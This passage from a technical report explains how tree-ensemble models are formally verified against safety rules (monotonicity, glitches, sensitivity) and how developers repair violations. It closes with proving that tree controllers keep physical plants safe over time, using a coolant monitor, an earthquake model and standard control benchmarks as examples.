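This gives a fast check. For each tree, a program compares every pair of leaves that two inputs differing only in temperature could reach, and confirms that the leaf reached at the higher temperature has a value at least as high as the other's. A tree with 64 leaves has 2,016 pairs of leaves, so 100 such trees need at most 201,600 comparisons.

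The coolant monitor passes this check for both inputs:

- **Tree 1.** Raising the temperature past 330 °C raises the output from −0.5 to 0.7 or 0.2. Raising the flow past 60% lowers it from 0.7 to 0.2, or leaves it at −0.5 if the temperature is below 330 °C.
- **Tree 2.** Raising the temperature past 350 °C raises the output from −0.4 to 0.1, or leaves it at 0.6 if the flow is below 40%. Raising the flow past 40% lowers it from 0.6 to −0.4 or 0.1.

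The monitor still violates R1 because it raises no alarm at 345 °C and 70% flow. Monotonicity determines the direction of change but not the temperature at which the alarm starts, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would be monotone.

However, monotonicity makes R1 easier to check. The lowest score in R1's region must be at the region's lowest temperature and highest flow, 340 °C and 100%. The score there is −0.2, so a single run of the model disproves the rule. A score above 0 at that point would have proved R1 for the whole region.

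An ensemble can be monotone even if some of its trees are not. Suppose one tree outputs 0 below 330 °C and 0.5 above, while another outputs 0 below 330 °C and −0.1 above. The second tree's output falls, but the sum rises from 0 to 0.4. Such trees are likely in boosted models, where later trees correct earlier ones and may have to lower a score. Checking each tree separately is therefore sound but incomplete, and when that check fails, the verifier has to compare two copies of the whole ensemble.

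Ordinary training often produces models that aren't monotone. Chandra and colleagues knew of no tool that checked ensembles for monotonicity, so they tested ten public models at 10,000 random points each. They found violations at 0.6% to 35% of the points. Kumar's constrained earthquake model avoided such violations for shaking but lost some accuracy.

Some of the violations may be correct behaviour, because not every physical relationship is monotone. A machine may vibrate most at a certain speed and less above and below it. A monitor that has to recognise this can't be monotone in speed.

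### Glitches

Chandra and colleagues define a narrower type of fault, the glitch, for models that don't have to be monotone. A glitch is a sudden reversal, in which the output drops and recovers, or rises and falls back, as one input increases slightly. It involves three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in input i, with x between the other two. The output at x must be either lower than both of the others or higher than both, and the change must be steep enough:

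min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / (x⁺ᵢ − x⁻ᵢ) ≥ α.

The user sets the minimum steepness α. A monotone model has no glitches, because its output never reverses.

Suppose a third tree in the coolant monitor subtracted 0.5 from the score between 355 and 356 °C and added nothing elsewhere. At 70% flow, the score would be 0.3 at 354 °C, −0.2 at 355.5 °C and 0.3 again at 357 °C. The alarm would start, stop and start again as the plant heated up. An operator who saw the alarm clear might stop investigating.

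Chandra and colleagues search for glitches by putting three copies of the ensemble into a mixed-integer program. They prove that the problem is NP-complete even for trees with four levels. Their search returns only reversals in which the predicted class also changes and then changes back.

Two of their 15 test models have industrial subjects, although both are public examples from the data-science site Kaggle. One predicts machine failures with 302 trees and 16 inputs. It had glitches in 11 of the inputs, and the solver proved that the other five had none. The other model detects defects in steel plates with 500 trees and 21 inputs, and it had glitches in 19 of them. The solver took an average of about 13 minutes per input for the machine model and 10 for the steel model. The SMT solver Z3 didn't finish any input for either model within its 5,000-second limit.

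These counts may make the models look worse than they are. Chandra and colleagues set α to only 0.001, with every input scaled from 0 to 1, so almost any reversal that changes the class would qualify as a glitch. The magnitude of the steepest glitch is more informative. It was 2.66 in the steel model, far higher than in any other model in the study. In the machine-failure model, the steepest glitch the solver found before it ran out of time had a magnitude of 0.03.

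A glitch may also lie where no real input can occur. In a breast-cancer model, Chandra and colleagues found that the predicted likelihood of cancer fell from 0.80 to 0.29 and then rose to 0.71 as one measure of cell shape increased slightly. Three oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense. But the same input also gives the standard error of the cell radius as −0.6. A standard error can't be negative, so no real input could have these values, as with the impossible house in the Hitachi study.

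Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but they have not yet tested this.

### Sensitivity to particular inputs

A robustness check lets every input change a little, while a sensitivity check lets a few chosen inputs change by any amount and keeps the rest fixed. Much of the research on sensitivity is about fairness, where the chosen inputs might be a person's sex or race. In a plant, the same check can show what happens when a sensor fails completely. If a monitor is insensitive to a sensor's input, no reading from that sensor, however wrong, can change the monitor's output.

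The coolant monitor is sensitive to flow. At 345 °C, it raises an alarm at 30% flow but not at 80%, so a flow sensor stuck at 80% could hide a loss of coolant. At 350 °C or more, it always raises an alarm, so it is insensitive to flow. The monitor is also sensitive to temperature, as it should be. Sensitivity is a fault only when the input should not decide the outcome by itself.

Some changes of class matter less than others, because the score may only move from just below 0 to just above it. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a gap p to the definition of sensitivity. A model is sensitive with gap p if there are two inputs that differ only in the chosen features, one with a probability of at least 0.5 + p and the other with a probability of at most 0.5 − p.

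Their experiments use p = 0.15, so a model counts as sensitive if one score is at least 0.62 and another is at most −0.62. The coolant monitor is sensitive to temperature, because at 50% flow its score is −0.9 at 320 °C and 0.8 at 360 °C. It is not sensitive to flow, because no change in flow alone moves the score that far. The stuck flow sensor could still switch off the alarm at 345 °C, where the score of −0.2 corresponds to a probability of 0.45. An engineer would therefore want the version without a gap for an alarm.

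Ahmad and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a single input and trees with three levels. Their tool, SensPB, encodes the two copies of the ensemble as constraints on weighted sums of Boolean variables. It rounds the leaf values in the direction that makes a violation easier to find, so if it finds none, the model is certainly not sensitive at the chosen gap. A reported violation, however, may fall slightly short of the gap.

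SensPB's running time depends heavily on the model. On a model with 80 trees and 8 inputs, it averaged 8 seconds per input, compared with 106 seconds for an ordinary SMT encoding. It took 15 seconds on a 50-tree model with 784 inputs, which the SMT encoding did not solve within an hour. On a model with 100 eight-level trees and 28 inputs, SensPB averaged about 20 minutes and reached the one-hour limit for some inputs.

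### Counting the sensitive regions

A single pair of inputs is enough to make a model sensitive, so a yes-or-no answer can't distinguish a rare oddity from a widespread problem. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count the regions affected. They divide the input range at every threshold in the ensemble. For the coolant monitor, this gives three intervals for temperature and three for flow, so there are nine regions:

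| Temperature | Flow below 40% | Flow 40% to below 60% | Flow 60% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 330 °C | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 330 °C to below 350 °C | 1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 350 °C or more | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A region is sensitive to flow if changing only the flow, across at most a set number of thresholds, can change the score by more than a set gap. With a limit of one threshold and a gap of 0.9, four of the nine regions are sensitive. They are the two left-hand regions in each of the first two rows, where the score changes by 1.0.

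The count measures changes in the score rather than in the alarm. Between 330 and 350 °C, the alarm stays on in both sensitive regions. It switches off when the flow passes 60%, but the score changes by only 0.5, so that step isn't counted. The method also gives every region equal weight, although the largest here covers eight times the area of the smallest.

For larger ensembles, XCount, the tool by Naik and colleagues, splits the problem by fixing the chosen inputs to one pair of intervals at a time, which removes many branches from the trees. It then combines the results by random sampling to avoid counting a region twice. This gives an estimate with guaranteed accuracy, which in the experiments meant at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count.

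Naik and colleagues tried 3,194 problems on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with three to six levels, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. XCount solved 1,552 of them, and the best alternative solved 721. XCount finished fewer than half of the problems on ensembles with more than 400 thresholds, so counting is practical only for smaller models than a search for one violation can handle.

They also used the count to compare models trained on census data with increasing amounts of regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Accuracy hardly changed, but the number of sensitive regions fell as the penalty increased. They divided the input range at the combined thresholds of all the models, because otherwise a model with more thresholds would have had more regions to count.

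## What developers do when a property fails

The coolant monitor breaks R1 because its score is −0.2 from 340 °C to just below 350 °C when the flow is 60% or more. Its developer first has to decide whether the monitor or the rule is wrong. Kuruma and colleagues point out that counterexamples show only that a model differs from what someone expected, so an engineer still has to examine each one. The table lists the main responses.

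| Response | Applied to the coolant monitor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Train new trees under a constraint | Accuracy may fall, and the developer has to check every rule again |
| Move the alarm threshold | Raise an alarm at scores above −0.25 instead of 0 | Extra alarms between 330 and 340 °C |
| Filter the inputs and use a fallback | Send readings from 340 to just below 350 °C with flow of 60% or more to separate software | The developer has to write and check that software |
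| Revise the rule | Start R1 at 350 °C | Later warnings |

### Retraining with constraints

Kumar tried retraining on his earthquake model, which does a monitor's job and broke all four of these rules:

- **Groundwater.** The model never predicts spreading where the groundwater is more than 5 m deep.
- **Shaking.** Stronger shaking never lowers the score.
- **Distance.** The model never predicts spreading more than 2.5 km from a free face with shaking below 0.35 g.
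- **Flat ground.** The distance rule holds on slopes below 0.1%.

Any model that satisfies the distance rule also satisfies the flat-ground rule. The 5 m limit is cautious, because earlier research found hardly any surface effects where groundwater was deeper than 3 to 4 m.

Kumar trains a model for accuracy, checks it against the rules, uses the counterexamples to choose a fix, and then checks the new model. His fix was to add monotone constraints, which make training produce a model whose output only rises or only falls as a given input increases. He applied them to XGBoost and to explainable boosting machines. An explainable boosting machine adds up one curve for each input and one table for each pair of inputs, all built from small trees. The curves are step functions, so the model's output is also constant within boxes of the input space, and an SMT solver can check it.

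| Model | Constrained inputs | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | None | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | 82.5% |
| XGBoost | Groundwater, distance, shaking | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken | 69.3% |
| Boosting machine | None | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | 80.1% |
| Boosting machine | Shaking | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken | 70.5% |
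| Boosting machine | All four | Broken | Proved | Proved | Proved | 67.2% |

A model that always predicted "no spreading" would satisfy all four rules. It would be right at about 58% of the sites, because the ground spread at 3,055 of the 7,291. The most constrained model is only about nine percentage points more accurate than that.

The constraints could not enforce the groundwater rule because they control the order of the scores but not their level. The coolant monitor is monotone but breaks R1 for the same reason. Adding a large constant to every score would keep a model monotone but make it predict spreading at every site, including those with deep groundwater.

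In one counterexample, the constrained XGBoost model predicted spreading, with a score of 0.221, at a site only 11 m from a free face, with groundwater 5.014 m deep. Deeper groundwater can't raise this model's score, but it may not lower the score enough to outweigh the other inputs. The fully constrained boosting machine came closer to satisfying the rule. In its counterexample, the groundwater is 5.003 m deep and the score is 0.012, a probability of 50.3%.

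Other methods use the counterexamples during training. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) describes a program that adds a tree to improve accuracy and then calls a verifier. Each counterexample becomes a constraint on the model, and the program searches for a model that meets all the constraints so far. When the verifier finds no more violations, the program adds the next tree. Because the constraints accumulate, a later fix can't undo an earlier one, as it can in ordinary retraining.

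For the coolant monitor, the counterexample at 345 °C and 80% flow reaches a leaf with value 0.2 in Tree 1 and one with value −0.4 in Tree 2. To repair R1, the two values must add up to more than 0. Raising −0.4 to −0.1 would achieve this, but inputs between 330 and 340 °C can also reach both leaves, so the monitor would raise new alarms there.

The developer could avoid the extra alarms by adding a third tree:

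t₃ = if T < 340 then 0 else 0.3.

This raises every score at 340 °C or more by 0.3, so the lowest becomes 0.1, and nothing changes below 340 °C. Jain and colleagues use a similar method for controllers, with extra trees that penalise actions the controller must not take. The result is still an ordinary ensemble, so the same verifier can check it. But the extra trees can become very large when the condition for an action combines many alternatives.

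### Why SHAP ranked the groundwater last

Engineers often look for faults with a feature-importance method instead of a verifier. SHAP, a popular one, divides a model's score for one input among that input's features. Kumar applied it to a site where the unconstrained XGBoost model broke the groundwater rule by predicting spreading with a probability of 91%, even though the groundwater was 5.65 m deep.

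| Input | Value | SHAP contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to free face | 1.21 km | +1.67 |
| Shaking | 0.51 g | +0.61 |
| Slope | 4.86% | +0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | 5.65 m | −0.12 |

SHAP correctly ranked groundwater last, because it had the smallest effect on the score. That small effect is the error, since the rule requires groundwater this deep to lower the score enough to rule out spreading. SHAP measures only the effect each input had, so it doesn't show that groundwater should have had a larger one. An engineer who looked only at the largest contributions would see strong shaking and a steep slope, and might accept the prediction.

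### A real trade-off, or rules and data that disagree

Kumar trained 33 versions of the models with different sizes and settings. The unconstrained ones were 74.0% to 84.2% accurate and the constrained ones 67.2% to 70.5%. No version was both more than 80% accurate and fully compliant with the rules. One rule accounts for nearly all of the accuracy lost in making the models physically consistent.

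The boosting machine lost 9.6 points when Kumar constrained shaking alone, and only 3.3 more when he constrained the other three inputs. A developer could also enforce the groundwater and distance rules without retraining, by capping the score at 0 wherever they apply. Kumar mentions capping outputs as a possible extension. Capping would change the accuracy only at sites where the rules apply, and hardly any sites fall under the distance rule.

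Adding the cap to the constrained XGBoost model would make it obey all four rules. The shaking rule would still hold because, wherever the cap applies at one level of shaking, it also applies at every weaker level with the other inputs unchanged. It remains unclear why the shaking rule lowers accuracy so much.

A study of the same earthquake suggests that the data themselves conflict with the rule. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes a boosting machine trained with elevation as a fifth input. Its curve for shaking is positive from about 0.42 to 0.51 g and strongly negative above that, so the strongest shaking lowers the predicted risk. The study found a similar problem with shallow groundwater, which should raise the risk. Only 21 training sites had groundwater less than 0.7 m deep, and two of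 them had lateral spreading. Of the 35 sites with groundwater less than 1.2 m deep and shaking over 0.51 g, only two had lateral spreading.

Hsiao and colleagues suspect that a missing input, such as soil type, explains this. If the most strongly shaken sites happened to have firm soil, they would have spread less often than weakly shaken sites on loose soil. On any one type of soil, stronger shaking would still increase the risk. The physical rule would then hold, but a model without soil type as an input would fit the data better by violating it.

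The developers corrected their model by hand, replacing the curves for groundwater, shaking and distance, along with parts of the related tables. Accuracy fell from 80% to 75%. False predictions of spreading rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of test sites, while missed cases fell from 13.2% to 12.8%. One would expect this if some sites looked dangerous on the available inputs but had soil that resisted spreading.

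One such site lies 90 m from a river and experienced shaking of 0.52 g, but did not spread. The original model predicted this correctly, mainly because its combined term for distance and shaking lowered the score by 3.7. In the corrected model, the same term raises the score by 3.2, and the model wrongly predicts spreading. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model was right for the wrong reason. They did not prove that the corrected model satisfies the shaking rule, and it may not, because they left the table that combines shaking with elevation unchanged.

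The accuracy gap therefore seems to come largely from a conflict between the rules and this data, so it is a poor estimate of how much accuracy models generally lose when they are made physically consistent. All the test sites come from the same earthquake as the training sites, so a model can score better by learning coincidences specific to that earthquake. In another earthquake, the strongest shaking might reach loose soil, and the constrained model could then be more accurate. Tests on other earthquakes, or with soil type as an input, would help settle this.

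A plant developer can face the same problem. If operators always turn up the cooling when a machine runs hot, the data may show fewer failures at high temperatures. A monitor trained without the cooling setting could then predict a lower risk of failure at higher temperatures. Before accepting a loss of accuracy, the developer should check whether the model lacks an input that would reconcile the rule with the data.

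### Moving the alarm threshold

Developers can change the alarm threshold without changing the trees. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when f(x) > t. A rule that requires an alarm throughout a region holds exactly when t is below the lowest score there, and a rule that requires no alarm throughout a region holds exactly when t is at least the highest score there. A verifier that returns these scores therefore also gives the range of thresholds that satisfy each rule.

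For the coolant monitor, the conditions are:

- R1 requires t < −0.2.
- R2 requires t < 0.1.
- R3 requires t ≥ −0.9.

Any threshold from −0.9 to just below −0.2 satisfies all three rules, so setting it to −0.25 repairs R1. This change also adds alarms from 330 °C to just below 340 °C when the flow is 60% or more, because the score there is −0.2 too. This region is 2.7% of the input range. None of the three rules covers it, so verification can't show whether the new alarms would be useful or a nuisance.

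Gisolfi used only this method to make his two hospital forests satisfy clinical rules. Each leaf in these forests stores the share of its training examples that were severe, and the tree votes for a high-severity alert if that share meets a threshold. If a rule that requires alerts is satisfied at one threshold, it is therefore also satisfied at every lower one, so Gisolfi tried 50 thresholds and kept the highest that satisfied each rule.

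The table shows the results for inputs within 0.08 and 0.25 standard deviations of a training example.

| Condition that requires an alert | Doctor's forest, 0.08 | Doctor's forest, 0.25 | Nurse's forest, 0.08 | Nurse's forest, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen 75% or less | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Heart rate 20 or less | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Heart rate above 130 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
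| Breathing rate above 30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Blood oxygen 85% or less and breathing rate above 30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Diastolic pressure above 100 and systolic above 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the nurse's forest satisfies three of the rules in the smaller neighbourhood. The threshold must drop to 0.27 for the forest to satisfy every rule except the one on blood pressure, or to 0.14 in the larger neighbourhood. Each reduction also produces more alerts for patients the rules don't cover. Gisolfi suggests that clinicians could accept some risk of breaking a rule in return for fewer errors overall.

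The remedy fails where the table shows 0, because the forest then always raises an alert. This may happen because some paths through the trees never test the input in the rule, a possibility Gisolfi raises for the doctor's forest and high heart rates. Changing the threshold can't add the missing test, so the developer has to retrain the model or handle those inputs separately.

Changing the threshold would not fix Kumar's unconstrained XGBoost model either. Its score at the site with groundwater at 5.65 m was 2.31, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. To obey the groundwater rule, the model could predict spreading only above that probability, and it would probably miss many sites where the ground did spread. The shaking rule applies to the score itself, so changing the threshold does not affect whether the model obeys it.

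The fully constrained boosting machine is a better candidate for raising the threshold. Because its score is monotone in all four inputs, the highest score in the groundwater rule's region is at one corner, with groundwater just over 5 m, no distance to the free face, and the steepest slope and strongest shaking allowed. Running the model once at that corner would show how far to raise the threshold. The other three rules would still hold, but the effect on accuracy would depend on how high that score is.

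### From one counterexample to an input filter

In *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model* (2019), Sato, Kuruma and colleagues at Hitachi doubted that retraining could remove every fault, because retraining affects the whole model and can introduce new faults. They left the model unchanged and added a filter that sends any input that might break a rule to separate software, which can handle the input in another way or reject it.

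The filter needs the locations of the violations, but a solver returns only one counterexample at a time. The method therefore expands each counterexample into a violation range, a box that contains it and the violations around it.

1. The solver finds a counterexample, such as 345 °C at 80% flow. This point is the initial range.
2. The program examines a strip next to the range, one hundredth of the input's full range in width. For temperature, the first strip runs from 345 to 346.5 °C. If the solver finds a violation there, the program adds the strip to the range.
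3. It does the same for lower temperatures and for flow in both directions, and continues until no neighbouring strip contains a violation. The range now covers 339 to 351 °C and 60% to 100% flow.
4. If the range has grown past any strips without violations, the program cuts it along their edges and discards outer pieces in which the solver finds no violation. There are no such strips in this example.
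5. The program excludes the range from the formula and asks the solver for another counterexample. If there is one, the process starts again from that point. If not, the solver has proved that every violation lies within the ranges found so far.

One sixth of this range obeys R1, because the violations run only from 340 °C to just below 350 °C. Narrower strips would reduce the excess but require more solver calls. For a model this small, the developer can read the exact limits from the trees and the rule. A filter for 340 °C ≤ T < 350 °C and q ≥ 60%, with a fallback that always raises the alarm, removes every violation of R1 and changes no other output.

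Sato and colleagues tested the method on a house-price model with 100 three-level trees and seven inputs. One rule required a price of at least $500,000 for houses with 7,000 square feet or more of living area. The program found one violation range in about 18 minutes, using 822 calls to the solver. Removing pieces without violations reduced the range's volume by 26%. The remaining pieces still filled more than a third of the region the rule covers, so a filter built from them would divert a large share of valid inputs.

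Deeper trees quickly made the method impractical. With four levels instead of three, the same rule took almost five hours, and with five levels it took about 70 hours. For three-level trees, the program finished within 24 hours for up to 250 trees on this rule and 180 on another. Coarser settings raised the limit of 180 trees to 220 and cut the time for 180 trees from 23.5 to 7.6 hours, but nearly tripled the volume of the ranges. Sato and colleagues conclude that the method is practical for fewer than about 200 trees with fewer than five levels. Kumar's XGBoost model has 100 trees with five levels, so it would be too deep.

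If the program runs out of time, the ranges it has found may not contain every violation. The developer can still use them to decide where to collect more training data, but a filter based on them would not guarantee that the rule holds.

### Checking the output instead

A program can also check each output as the model runs and replace any that breaks a rule. Sato and colleagues prefer the input filter because it is faster, since it acts before the model runs. Most tree models run so quickly that this saves little time.

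For rules such as R1, the output check has a clear advantage because it replaces only outputs that break the rule. The software raises an alarm whenever the temperature is 340 °C or more, whatever the trees compute. The check needs no solver and works for an ensemble of any size. Verification is still useful because it shows in advance where the software will replace the model's output. If the model breaks a rule across most of the region where the rule applies, the developer may decide that the model isn't fit for use.

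An output check of this kind can't enforce monotonicity or robustness, because those properties compare the outputs for two inputs and the software processes only one reading at a time. The developer has to change the model or prove these properties beforehand.

Both methods depend on the fallback. For a monitor, the fallback can simply be an alarm, although this may cause false alarms. A controller needs a fallback that can run the plant or shut it down safely. The fallback can also be another trained model. *Rule Mining for Correcting Classification Models* (2023) describes patching, a framework that finds regions where a classifier tends to be wrong and sends inputs in those regions to a second model. The developer must then also verify the second model.

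### Revising the rule

Sometimes the rule is wrong, or stricter than anyone needs. For example, the unconstrained XGBoost model breaks Kumar's distance rule only on almost flat ground between 2.500 and 2.505 km from a free face. The solver found a violation in 0.19 seconds. Kumar also tested the model on a grid of 1.6 billion points and found none, because the points were about 16 m apart and the strip where the model breaks the rule is only 5 m wide.

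The strip is real but has little practical importance. Kumar chose 2.5 km because it was farther than any documented spreading in Christchurch, and 2.51 km would serve the same purpose. Moving the limit those few metres would remove two of the model's four failures, because the model would then satisfy both the distance rule and the flat-ground rule.

Changing the limit would not help with the groundwater rule, however. Kumar repeated the check with limits from 3 to 6 m, and the model broke the rule every time. The input range ends at 6.05 m, so the fault has to be in the model.

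Raising R1's limit from 340 to 350 °C would let the verifier prove R1 for the coolant monitor without changing any alarms. In the earlier example of a plant that trips at 360 °C, operators would have five minutes' warning instead of ten. The verifier can't determine whether five minutes is enough, so that decision belongs to the engineers who set the original limit.

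## Proving that a tree controller keeps a physical system safe over time

A controller can obey its rule at every reading and still let the plant reach a dangerous state. Consider a one-tree controller that reads the coolant temperature T every 10 seconds and sets an emergency valve:

if T ≤ 340 then keep the valve closed, else open it.

Suppose the temperature rises by 3 °C a second with the valve closed and falls by 2 °C a second with it open. A verifier can prove that the tree opens the valve at every reading above 340 °C. But if the controller takes a reading every 10 seconds and one reading is exactly 340 °C, the valve stays closed until the next reading, when the temperature would be 370 °C. A plant that trips at 360 °C would shut down before then. With a reading every 2 seconds, the same tree would keep the temperature at or below 346 °C, so the plant's safety depends on the time between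 readings as well as on the rule.

### The controlled system and the reach-avoid property

Schilling and colleagues combine the plant, the tree and the timing in a decision-tree controlled system (f, D, τ):

- f is the plant's equations, dx/dt = f(x, u), which give the rate at which the state x changes under the action u.
- D is the tree, which returns an action for every state.
- τ is the control period, the time between readings.

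The controller holds the action D(x(kτ)) from the reading at time kτ until the next reading. In the coolant example, x is the temperature, f is +3 or −2 depending on the valve, and τ is 10 seconds.

The reach-avoid property also needs a set of starting states X₀, a goal region G, a forbidden region E and a limit of K control periods. It holds if, for every x(0) in X₀, there is a time t* ≤ Kτ such that

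x(t*) is in G, and x(t) is outside E for every t from 0 to t*.

The second condition covers every moment up to t*, including those between readings.

### Following a set of states around the loop

A simulation follows one starting state at a time, so it can't cover a whole range of them. Schilling and colleagues follow the whole set at once:

1. The verifier pushes the set of states down the tree. If the set lies entirely on one side of a comparison, the verifier follows that branch. If not, it splits the set and follows both.
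2. Each part now has a single action. From the plant's equations, the verifier computes a region that contains every state the part can pass through during the next period, and a smaller one for the states at the end of the period.
3. It checks the larger region against the forbidden region and returns to step 1 with the smaller one.
4. It stops at the time limit, or earlier if a round produces no new states.

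Suppose the coolant starts between 305 and 315 °C. The tree keeps the valve closed at all of these temperatures, so 10 seconds later the coolant is between 335 and 345 °C. The tree's threshold at 340 °C then splits this range in two.

| Time | Lower part at 10 s, followed onwards | Valve | Upper part at 10 s, followed onwards | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 335 to 340 °C | closed | above 340 to 345 °C | open |
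| 20 s | 365 to 370 °C | open | above 320 to 325 °C | closed |
| 30 s | 345 to 350 °C | open | above 350 to 355 °C | open |
| 40 s | 325 to 330 °C | closed | above 330 to 335 °C | closed |
| 50 s | 355 to 360 °C | open | above 360 to 365 °C | open |
| 60 s | 335 to 340 °C | closed | above 340 to 345 °C | open |

The ranges at 60 seconds are the same as at 10 seconds, so the pattern repeats from there. The one-minute calculation therefore proves that the temperature never exceeds 370 °C, however long the plant runs. A set of states that leads to no new states is called a fixpoint.

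### What happens between readings

Real plants rarely change at a constant rate, and their equations often have no exact solution. Schilling and colleagues therefore describe sets of states with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval wide enough to contain the error.

Suppose the valve opens at a temperature between 355 and 357 °C, but the cold water takes a few seconds to have an effect. A Taylor model for the next 10 seconds might be

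T = 356 + s + 3t − 0.4t² ± 0.2,

where t is the time in seconds and s, between −1 and 1, stands for the uncertainty in the starting temperature. At t = 10, it gives a range of 344.8 to 347.2 °C, which the verifier passes to the tree. Over the whole period, it gives a maximum of about 362.8 °C, which the verifier compares with the forbidden region.

If the plant trips at 360 °C, this controller is unsafe, even though both readings are below that temperature. A verifier that checked only the readings would miss the violation. According to Schilling and colleagues, earlier work on tree controllers had this weakness, and their algorithm was the first to verify such controllers in continuous time.

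Splitting a set is the main source of error. A curved set is hard to cut exactly, so the verifier cuts the smallest box around it instead. The box also contains states that the plant can't reach. The verifier has to track these too, and after many splits they can make the computed region much too large. The method is still sound, but it is incomplete, because the computed region can touch the forbidden region even when the plant can't reach it.

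The structure of the tree helps limit these errors. If a set reaches several leaves that all hold the same action, the verifier doesn't need to split it. An engineer can also divide the starting states into smaller sets, so that each is more likely to fall entirely on one side of a threshold.

### Why no verifier can settle every case

Schilling and colleagues prove that the reach-avoid problem is undecidable without a time limit, which means no program can answer it correctly in every case. This is true even for the simplest plants, where each action changes the state at a fixed rate, as in the coolant example.

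The proof shows that a tree and such a plant can together run any computer program. It uses programs that have two counters and can only add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. These programs can compute anything a computer can.

The plant's state consists of the two counters and the current line number. The tree first finds the line number with a series of comparisons and then, if the instruction requires it, tests whether a counter is zero. The leaf it reaches holds the amounts to add to the three values. For the instruction "add 1 to the first counter and go to the next line", the leaf holds (1, 0, 1). The plant adds these amounts over one control period, and the tree then reads the new state.

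The stop instruction sets the line number to 0, which is the goal region. A verifier that could always determine whether the system reaches its goal could therefore determine whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

With a time limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete for these simple plants. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though possibly in a very long time. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems that arise for tree ensembles. Checking one output of a single tree is easy, so the difficulty comes from the loop between the tree and the plant.

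In the worst case, each round of the algorithm splits every set into as many parts as the tree has leaves, so a tree with L leaves produces Lᴷ sets after K periods. With three leaves and 25 periods, that is about 850 billion sets. In practice, most sets reach only one leaf, or several leaves with the same action.

### Results for four test systems

Schilling and colleagues tested their method on a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) and three standard control problems. The verification times in their results table, which are averages over 10 runs, differ from those in the accompanying text, so this report's table shows both.

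| System | Task | Nodes in the tree | Levels | Time, results table | Time, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | Follow a planned path within a corridor | 177 | 10 | 84 s | 6.5 min |
| Cart-pole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 5 | 2 | 15 s | 40 s |
| Acrobot, first tree | Swing a two-part arm up to a set height | 7 | 2 | 101 s | 100 s |
| Acrobot, second tree | The same | 9 | 3 | 113 s | 112 s |
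| Mountain-car | Drive a weak car up a hill by first rolling back | 9 | 3 | 7 s | 16 s |

The method proved the required property in every case. For the quadrotor, the proof covers 30 control periods of 0.2 seconds. The mountain-car always reaches the top within 132 discrete steps.

The cart-pole controller pushes the cart left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 or its angular velocity is at most −0.201, and otherwise pushes it right. The verifier found a fixpoint, so the proof that the angle never exceeds 0.06 holds for unlimited time. Schilling and colleagues give this limit in degrees, but their equations appear to use radians, which would make it about 3.4 degrees.

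The fixpoint covers only the pole's angle and angular velocity. The cart's position and speed affect neither the tree's decisions nor the motion of the pole, so the verifier could leave them out. The proof therefore shows that the pole stays up forever on an endless track, but not that the cart would stay on a track of limited length.

A general verifier for systems that switch between modes of behaviour did much worse. On the cart-pole problem, it analysed the first four of 25 control periods in 22 seconds, then got stuck the first time it had to split the set of states. It had to consider every possible switch between actions, while the new method follows only the branches the current states can reach.

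Schilling and colleagues point out that, apart from the quadrotor's, the trees are very small, and that the control tasks are easy enough not to need a tree. The fixpoint check doesn't apply to plants whose equations change over time. The method also failed in a preliminary attempt at a harder version of the cart-pole problem, in which the pole starts hanging down. They found that tree size matters less than how often the set of states straddles a threshold where the action changes. A plant that hovers around such a threshold, as one controlled by a thermostat typically does, could therefore be hard to verify even with a small tree.

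### Trees that imitate neural networks

The trees in these tests learned to imitate the decisions of neural networks, a process called distillation. The quadrotor's tree, for example, learned from 500 decisions by a network. Developers often train a network first because training by trial and error works well for networks.

An earlier study verified the quadrotor's original network with a different tool. The study had to divide the starting states into 16 sets, and verifying each set took between 10 and 59 minutes. Verifying the tree required no such division, and the longer of its two reported times was 6.5 minutes.

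But a distilled tree only approximates the network, so a safety proof for one does not apply to the other. One of the networks that Jain and colleagues copied for their wall-avoiding robot was unsafe, but the tree ensembles trained on its decisions were safe because they turned in the last step before the wall instead of driving on. Nothing in the training had encouraged this, so an ensemble could just as easily be unsafe when its network is safe.

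*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by converting the network exactly into a decision tree. The method works for networks built from ReLU neurons, which output 0 if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Each comparison in the tree tests whether one neuron's input is positive. Once this is known for every neuron, the network's outputs are weighted sums of its inputs, and a few more comparisons find the largest output. The network can then run in the plant while the verifier works on the equivalent tree.

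These comparisons combine several inputs, so the tree's regions are not boxes. The tree can also become large. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, its size grows polynomially with layer width, but the exponent rises with the number of inputs. The trees for the cart-pole, which has four inputs, grew faster than those for the mountain-car, which has two.

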